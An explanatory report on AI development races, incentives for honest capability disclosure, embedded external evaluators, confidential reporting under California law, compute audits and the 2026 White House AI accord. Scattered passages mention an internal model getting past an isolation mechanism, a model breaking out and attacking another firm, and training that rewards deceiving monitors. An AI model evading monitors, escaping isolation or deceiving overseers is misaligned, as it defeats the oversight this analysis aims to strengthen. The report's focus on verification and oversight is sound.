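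Suppose Northern and Southern race with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, but its AI would fail one time in ten. Its chance of winning with a working AI would therefore drop slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice of safety level is s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risk because it is probably behind. Northern, with a capability of 1.6, chooses a safety level of 0.8, and Southern, with 1.4, chooses 0.7. Subtracting safety from capability gives Northern 0.8 and Southern 0.7, so Northern wins, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

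Now suppose both capabilities are public. If Northern still chose 0.8, Southern could win with a safety level just under 0.6, and it would prefer that to losing. Northern therefore has to cut its safety until Southern no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens when Northern's safety equals the gap in capability divided by e, here 0.2. At that level, Southern could win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. Northern still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 80 per cent.

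Knowing a rival's capability has the opposite effect when the teams' capabilities are far apart. If Southern's capability is only 0.4 and Northern doesn't know this, Northern still chooses a safety level of 0.8. If Northern does know, it can choose complete safety without falling behind.

The average risk depends on how often each situation occurs. For two teams, when µ is at least 1 + e, it is

(1 + e)² / (3µ²)

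if each team knows only its own capability, and

1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³ / (3eµ²)

if both capabilities are public. The table applies these formulas and the paper's other formulas, for smaller µ and more teams, to four cases.

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
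| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Doubling µ reduces the risk much more when capabilities are private than when they are public. If capabilities are private, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if the other team is weak too. When they are public, the winner may take risks whenever the two teams are close in capability. With five teams, the race is so dangerous that what they know about each other hardly matters.

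Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they acknowledge an exception in the last row. When enmity is low and teams can gain a lot by cutting corners, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to the safest case, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, so they know much more about their own capability than they did then.

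### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If Northern's score is higher than Southern's by d, Northern wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives Northern a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

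For two states with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so even close rivals that know each other's capabilities have less reason to do it. Public knowledge then mainly helps by showing some teams that they are too far behind to compete.

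It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Most models since GPT-4 have led for only a few months, which suggests that a small lead doesn't settle much. But if AI speeds up the work of building its successors, a company slightly ahead could pull away quickly. Amodei thinks this speedup has already begun, while Kapoor and colleagues expect slower change. If Amodei is right, the race is more decisive and there is more reason to keep exact positions from rivals. Another reason is that the leading companies were within a point of each other on a public index this autumn, and rivals who know each other's position are most likely to cut corners when they are close.

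Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and greatly increased its spending.

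They also use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give way. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built faster instead. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40.

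The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched that autumn, had a similar effect for the opposite reason. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons and did not set off a race.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them, and Khrushchev made a false claim rather than keeping quiet. His boast may be the closest parallel to AI companies, which gain customers and investors by looking advanced and can make their rivals hurry by exaggerating their lead.

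Both models first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. Suppose Northern wins with a safety level of 0.8 and Southern's is 0.4. If both teams' precautions count equally, the combined level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent instead of 20. Each team also has less reason to be careful, because its own caution now only partly protects it. This version fits AI better, since a trailing developer's internal model can do harm long before anyone wins.

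A laggard won't necessarily take the bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models states that can use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

The rivals in Emery-Xu's model cannot spy on each other, make agreements or choose what to reveal. *The IAEA Solution* adds a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. None of these race models includes a regulator. A confidential report to a regulator would not change the race if nothing leaked, but the regulator would still need to know whether it was true.

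### Getting a developer to report its stage honestly

David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a similar problem in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). Suppose a regulator sets the price a water company may charge. The company knows its own costs and the regulator doesn't, so a company with low costs gains by claiming they are high. Baron and Myerson proposed a menu of prices and subsidies, designed so that every company does best by choosing the option meant for its true costs.

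In this scheme, the regulator has to let the low-cost company earn some extra profit, or the company would claim to have high costs. The regulator can reduce that profit by making the high-cost option less attractive, for instance by lowering the subsidy and the amount the company may produce. A company whose costs really are high then gets worse terms than it would if the regulator knew its costs.

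An AI law could create the same temptation. Suppose it requires full testing, at $30 million, for advanced models and light testing, at $5 million, for the rest. Northern's new internal model is advanced, but only Northern knows this. If it reports that the model is no better than Southern's, it saves $25 million. A penalty deters it only if

chance of detection × penalty > $25 million

A penalty of $1 million does not deter Northern even if detection is certain. California's SB 53 sets that amount as the maximum for each violation, so the state would have to prove more than 25 violations to take away what Northern saved. (SB 53 has no graded tests of this kind, so the comparison is only about the size of the penalty.) A penalty of $100 million deters Northern once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent, and a penalty of $500 million does so once the chance exceeds 5 per cent.

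Large penalties might let legislators order fewer inspections, but they also raise costs for honest developers, because inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest laggard 5 per cent of the time, a $100 million penalty adds $5 million to the expected cost of light testing, doubling it to $10 million. With a $500 million penalty, Southern would expect to pay $30 million under either duty, so it would gain nothing from the lighter one.

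A menu of options relies less on catching developers that lie. Suppose a developer that chooses light testing must also wait three months before using the new model in its own AI research. The wait would cost Northern $40 million, because its model is good at research, but would cost Southern only $2 million.

| Option | Cost to Northern | Cost to Southern |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing | $30 million | $30 million |
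| Light testing and a three-month wait | $45 million | $7 million |

Northern chooses full testing and Southern chooses light testing, although nobody has measured either model. The menu separates them because the wait costs an advanced developer more than $25 million and a laggard less. A $26 million subsidy for full testing would not separate them, since both would then pay $4 million for it and choose it.

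Southern still loses $2 million on a wait whose only purpose is to stop Northern from misrepresenting its position. The regulator also needs a rough idea of what the wait costs each kind of developer. And someone has to check that Northern doesn't choose light testing and then use the model in its research anyway, so the menu replaces the hard task of measuring capability with the slightly easier one of monitoring use.

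In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole considered a regulator that can see what a company spends but not whether it could have spent less. Suppose a government hires laboratories to test AI models. One can do the work for $20 million if it economises, while another needs $40 million however hard it tries. The government lets each choose between a fixed fee of $28 million and repayment of its costs. The efficient laboratory takes the fee and keeps $8 million, and the other takes repayment. If the government offered only repayment, neither would have any reason to economise.

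Laffont and Tirole later studied repeated dealings between a company and its regulator. A company that reveals how much it can do may face tougher demands in future, so it has more to gain by hiding. If admitting that its model is advanced would put Northern in the stricter class for five years, lying would save it $125 million. A single $100 million penalty at the end would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. California's SB 27 could create this problem, because officials would review its limits every quarter.

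Other pressures make a company want to look advanced. If Northern would lose $40 million in contracts by publicly admitting it was behind, it wouldn't do so to save $25 million on tests. These pressures help the regulator only if the report is public. A company reporting in confidence can look weak to the regulator and strong to its customers, unless officials compare the report with what it tells investors.

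How easily a developer can hide its position depends on what is measured. It can inflate its pretraining loss with little effort. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that to look weak on a broad capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie, and an audit could catch the lie more easily. This protection is weaker for internal models because no customer depends on their performance.

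### Why silence can give a company away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why companies might disclose information even when no law requires it. Suppose four developers have tested their monitoring and found that it catches 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent of harmful actions, respectively. Customers know the four results but not which developer each belongs to. If no developer discloses its result, customers assume that each one's monitoring catches the average, 60 per cent.

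The developers at 90 and 70 gain by publishing, because customers now underrate them. Customers then know that the two silent developers scored 50 and 30, but not which scored which, so they assume each scored 40. The developer at 50 publishes to avoid being underrated. Only the developer at 30 is still silent, so customers can infer its score.

This argument relies on strong assumptions. Publishing must be free, customers must be able to verify published scores, and they must know that every developer has run the test. Everyone must agree on which results are good.

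Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed how a cost can stop the process. Suppose each percentage point in customers' estimates is worth $1 million to a developer, and publishing costs $25 million because it helps rivals. The developer at 90 gains $30 million and publishes. Customers now assume an average of 50 for the others. The developer at 70 would gain only $20 million, so it stays silent, and so do the two below it.

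Customers' expectations can restart the process. If customers had expected the developer at 70 to publish as well, they would have taken its silence to mean that it was one of the two worst, which average 40. Publishing would then be worth $30 million to it, more than the cost. Public calls for disclosure can therefore lead a company to publish even when the cost of publishing hasn't changed.

Something like this may have happened in November, after Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve despite the competitive disadvantage. thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI and added "More than Anthropic did!" He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hoped other companies would follow. On 30 November, thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish. Anthropic did so on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI.

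Anthropic also had a favorable result to publish. According to 机器之心, its November internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public form. But Kaplan presented the publication as a response "in kind", and he needed the figures to argue against limits based on loss alone. Under the theory, a company that feared looking weak would also have published, so this one exchange can't show which motive mattered.

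The process had not visibly gone further by 5 December. 机器之心 described curves from only these two companies and reported a call for Google to join them. Google may have less flattering figures, or it may think the commercial cost is too high. Developers that publish their weights have less choice about what they reveal, because anyone can run the model on a text and calculate its loss. But if they publish only the finished model, that calculation won't give its pretraining loss.

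A company can also publish without revealing its position. Competitors learned from Anthropic's curve how fast it was improving but not how its models compared with theirs. Anthropic's loss figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic splits words into many more tokens, as Davidmanheim notes. Compared directly, the figures would put the oldest model on Anthropic's curve, Claude 1 from March 2023 (0.313), far ahead of OpenAI's newest, an unreleased November model (0.732).

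Whether a disclosure is good news also depends on who receives it. Investors like a low loss, but a regulator might use it as a reason to make the developer wait. Strong monitoring pleases both, which might give developers a reason to compete to publish evidence of it, but DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework by June. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers took this as bad news, but evidently too few customers cared to make the two companies publish one.

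A regulator can put developers who stay silent at a disadvantage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method already common in aviation and nuclear power. A developer defines what "safe enough" means, argues that its system meets that standard, supplies evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. A reviewer examines this case before someone decides whether the system may go ahead. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer convincingly argues that it is safe.

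The law could apply the same presumption to a developer's stage by requiring full testing of every new model unless the developer proved that light testing was enough. Southern would save $25 million by proving this, and would do so if preparing the evidence and revealing it to a regulator cost less. Northern could no longer qualify for light testing by saying nothing. But Southern would have to show that its model lacks certain abilities, and a poorly designed test can make almost any model look weak. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and that there is little direct evidence of how well they work, although most people who use them think they work.

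### Developers that do not know their own stage

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that silence is harder to interpret when a company may not know the answer itself. Suppose five developers have never tested their monitoring and would average 60 per cent if they did. A sixth has tested its own and scored 30. If all six are silent, outsiders can assume only the overall average, 55, so the sixth looks much better than it is. A developer that expects a bad result can also skip the test so that it has nothing to hide. If every developer had to run the test, none could explain its silence by saying it had no result.

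Most of these models assume that a company knows its own position. Anthropic was unsure in August whether its acceleration had passed a factor of two, and could have reported in good faith that it was above or below that threshold.

Such uncertainty weakens penalties. Suppose Northern thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is advanced, and inspectors would catch half of all wrong reports. With a $100 million penalty, it expects to lose $5 million by choosing light testing, far less than the $25 million it saves. If Northern knew its model was advanced, the same penalty would deter it, because it would expect to lose $50 million. When it thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make it choose full testing.

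In the race model, it is dangerous for a developer to underestimate its own capability. If Northern has a capability of 1.6 but believes it is 1.0, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the risk of disaster when it wins rises from 20 to 50 per cent. A developer can also misjudge its precautions, which the model does not allow for. If Northern chooses a safety level of 0.8 but its isolation works less well than it thinks, so that the true level is 0.6, the risk doubles and Northern has no reason to slow down. OpenAI's internal model got past a mechanism that was supposed to isolate it, and a rule that only encouraged honest reporting would not have revealed that weakness beforehand.

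A shared screening test would help with honest mistakes. If a $2 million test reliably showed whether a model was advanced, Northern would no longer have to guess which duties applied, though it would still have to give the tester its best model.

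## Checking compliance without publishing secrets

Four competing developers have already trusted the same outside assessor with facts they would not have told each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents inside all four companies over the same four weeks. METR reported that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

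The assessor then has to keep those facts safe. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. They tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An assessor of several developers holds secrets from all of them, so one break-in could expose every developer's secrets.

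Getting a developer to show an assessor all the evidence is harder than getting the assessor to keep it secret. Even an assessor that keeps every secret can misjudge a developer's position if it has seen only part of the evidence.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

Huamani and Chan reported that Amodei pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman soon matched the pledge. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

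Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), its paper, explains why outsiders need such close access. Testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors the model everywhere employees use it.

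Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and to have no other significant business with the company. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, security and customers' data. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board and keep their funding even if the company dislikes their findings. Some signatories work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, but the conditions are a useful standard for judging what companies have agreed to since.

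Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work, and also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that Anthropic had given up any right to veto METR's publications and could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are close to what the open letter asked for. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR began in August and published three weeks after the announcement, so it is unclear how narrow the categories will be in practice.

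OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. The other two pilots are with Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

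| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models covertly undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, including an internal one, and selected tests |
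| What the company can keep out of the public report | Information in preset categories | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that their terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion.

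Transluce will be able to learn things about OpenAI's position that it can't publish. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may examine at least one internal-only model and read the model's raw reasoning, but may publish results only on released models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That keeps the internal results from OpenAI's rivals, but regulators won't receive them either.

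Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without the company's advance approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know if such an employee wanted to warn them about something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

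By December, access was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope greatly limits what Apollo can conclude. Suppose Northern did ten training runs this year, and one of them rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors. An evaluator who examined one run at random would have a one in ten chance of picking that one. If Northern chose the run, the chance could be close to zero.

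### Whether voluntary access is worth having

Evaluators have published many of their terms since September, which partly answers Elham Tabassi's objection that such auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Her point about control still applies, at least to OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Anthropic has given up more control, but it could still end the arrangement.

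Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and METR has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

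The point about staff is fair. Bot Mutiny reports that METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for the eleven-week assessment at Anthropic. But METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it has publicly criticized the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, whereas a captured assessor would probably have approved the report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

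Close access can also reveal practical faults. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, and the developer improved it in response.

Even with better access, an assessor couldn't check an AI company's safety the way a financial auditor checks accounts against established rules. As Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop standards for assessing safety if everyone has to rely on judgments whose evidence they can't see. On this view, confidential assessment has a drawback even when the assessor is honest and capable, because other researchers can't find the assessor's mistakes.

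Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution. The developer states specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their controls. A single counterexample would disprove this, but confirming it is much harder, and an evaluator who sees only part of one model's training can't do so. With a specific claim, readers at least know what the evaluators looked for, even if the evidence stays secret.

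### Confidential reports to government

A statute can compel companies to report. SB 53 requires them to send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must restrict the summaries to officials who need to see them, and both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report that combines the details of incidents and omits the companies' names.

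Removing names gives little protection when there are so few companies. If the account described a model that broke out of its isolation and attacked another firm, anyone who followed the news could guess whose it was. The office can leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, but then the public learns less about the incidents it most wants to understand.

Officials mostly learn what the company chose to write. Suppose Southern's summary concludes that its internal model poses a low risk. The office sees this conclusion and perhaps a few reasons, but SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check the tests. The office can compare the summaries and ask why one company leaves out a danger that the other four discuss. Employees and the public can also report what a company omitted.

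In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, Scott Singer and his colleagues describe a two-part bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. They think California will need to strengthen verification by building its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies. It will also need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

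They also warn that early choices will shape how California manages risk for years. One is how to sort reports by urgency. If developers send 200 reports a year and three describe a model evading its monitoring, officials who read them in order of arrival might reach the last of those three months late. Another is how detailed the frameworks should be, since officials can't check whether a developer has kept a vague promise.

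Few people have the expertise California will be looking for. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and proposed competing private certifiers, now works at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an official who reads five companies' confidential reports and then joins one of those companies will still know what the other four reported.

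ARI would give the federal government a closer view of the automation of AI research. Under rules adapted from those for publicly traded companies, each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that people reviewed. The public would get periodic reports that combine information from all the companies, and summaries limited to safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI describes as less commercially sensitive.

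The federal regulator could also check the information it received. Developers would have to keep records, and a standing team of examiners would look for missing tests, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

ARI would punish knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure alone. This removes one reason to lie, but a company might still lie to avoid the stricter reporting duties that a truthful filing could trigger. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company discovers a change, so a company that measured its progress carelessly could go longer without having to report.

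If the government couldn't keep up with inspections, ARI would let accredited private verifiers do some of them. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Eventually, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign a second. If their findings differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. These measures address the conflict of interest that undermined the credit-rating agencies, but they also mean that more people would know each developer's secrets.

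### Auditing how a company uses its chips

A proportional cap on research compute, such as the one in SB 27, requires someone to know how a company divides its chips between research and everything else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to find out and publish the answer without publishing the research. It has five steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used and, depending on the job, details such as who started it and which model, code or data it involved.
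2. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capability research or something else. The company also estimates how many chips are idle.
3. The company converts hours on different kinds of chip into a single unit, for instance the equivalent number of hours on an Nvidia H100.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.
5. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, the likely error and anything the auditor could not resolve.

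The conversion in step 3 can change the answer considerably. Suppose Northern uses 100,000 hours on an old chip to serve customers and 50,000 hours on a new chip for research. Research takes a third of the hours. But if the new chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour, research takes 125,000 of 225,000 units of work, or 56 per cent. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could notice if two developers rated the same chip very differently.

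In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to capability research and 19 per cent to customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training, so it counts as capability work too, bringing that total to 66 per cent. Competitors would learn these shares but not the methods behind them. If they knew roughly how many chips the company owned, they could also estimate the size of its research programme. The auditor would see far more, including logs that link jobs to people, code and data. These logs form a running record of the company's research, and leaking them could do more commercial damage than leaking a loss curve.

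The published report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be in it. Suppose 10 per cent of the computing power in this category really went to capability research. The chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from that tenth would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

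If the misclassified share were only 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent for one report but over 99 per cent across a year of fortnightly reports, provided each drew a new sample. Someone would still have to recognise from the project's description that it had been misclassified.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies strong reasons to make their figures look good. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. If the 6 per cent is a share of the company's total computing power, a developer that reports 15 per cent for research might be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than it reports. With an error of that size, auditors could distinguish a company at 15 per cent from one at 64, but could not enforce a cap to the last percentage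 point. In a blog version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail and published quickly because the matter was urgent.

Defining capability research is harder than counting chips. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition", but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large gains with the computing power that the definition leaves out.

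The boundary matters more to a company at its limit. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful, so the broad definition counts it as capability research. Northern would then have to give up other research to do it, which is an odd requirement for a safety rule. A narrower definition would leave room for such work but would also produce more disputes. An auditor would have to understand the research in detail to settle them, so classifying it more accurately would mean learning more of the company's secrets.

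They would publish the figures where false statements have legal consequences, first in the company's framework under SB 53 and later in its financial disclosures or under a specific legal duty. They expect directors to check their own company's figures more carefully if a mistake could make them liars. Even perfectly accurate figures would not show how capable the company's models are or whether its monitoring works. Northern and Southern could both report 15 per cent while Northern remained a year ahead.

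### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors into private factories whose owners have secrets unrelated to weapons. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, public or private. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, may give the suspected state as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival in the country. The state must then let them into the site within 108 hours, under a procedure called managed access.

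Under managed access, the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they will see. To protect secrets, it may:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals, or substances they break down into, are present
- have the inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
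- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

The inspected state must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. A state can reject an inspector only before it receives notice of an inspection.

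States requested no challenge inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so the full procedure is untested against anyone determined to cheat. The organisation's routine inspections of chemical plants are better evidence. It carried out about 240 a year before the pandemic, which suggests that an industry with valuable secrets can tolerate regular visits from inspectors who keep what they learn confidential.

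Several of these methods would work for software. Limiting a chemical analysis to the presence or absence of a substance is like testing a model and reporting only whether it passed. An inspector could run a secret test text through Northern's model, on a computer that both sides had examined, and learn only whether the loss was above 0.80. Random selection would help Apollo Research with its problem at OpenAI, since an evaluator who could examine only one training run would at least know that the company had not picked it. The duty to explain hidden items is also stricter than SB 53's rule on redactions, which requires a company to justify a redaction but not to show in some other way that the missing material is harmless.

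Other parts depend on the nature of chemicals. Making a nerve agent takes equipment and leaves residues, which a factory would struggle to remove in 108 hours. A developer can copy or delete a model in much less time, and the main traces are in the developer's own records. The convention also has agreed lists of dangerous chemicals, and a laboratory can identify these chemicals reliably. Developers and governments have no agreed list of dangerous abilities, and they disagree about how to test for most of them.

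Northern can't prove how fast AI is accelerating its research without revealing how advanced it is, because the inspector needs the same fact that Northern wants to keep secret. A chemical company, by contrast, can usually prove that it makes no weapons without revealing how it makes its products. If the inspector records only a yes-or-no answer, less information leaves the company, but rivals still learn something if anyone publishes that answer.

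A chemical inspection also covers a site at only one point in time. The convention limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more, which is reasonable for a factory that would need months to convert to making weapons. A developer may change its internal model every week, so an inspector who visited twice a year would miss most versions. Frequent checks require people or measuring systems that stay inside the company, and companies have so far kept the most control over these arrangements.

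## Whether rivals would sign an agreement and keep to it

Five rival AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the same safety text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

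The developers that signed the Trump AI accord agreed on it within about a week. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. He told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", but no developer from outside the United States signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch.

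### What the accord asks of each company

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments, which originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines on 3 December.

| Commitment | Deadline | What each company still decides |
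|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 | The team's size, and whether it can stop a release |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | Whom to hire, and what the auditor may see and publish |
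| An independent board committee that receives the teams' and auditors' reports | The company will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What counts as fixing a problem |

The pact gives companies a common procedure but sets very few minimum requirements, which helps to explain why companies at different stages could all sign it. It doesn't cap capability or research, and no company has to reveal how advanced its models are. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

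Signing also required little change from the leaders because, as Deutscher notes, the companies had already adopted several of the practices. It may require more of xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But xAI could meet the December deadline with a handful of staff, and outsiders would have no basis in the accord for calling the team too small.

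### What "morally binding" has meant so far

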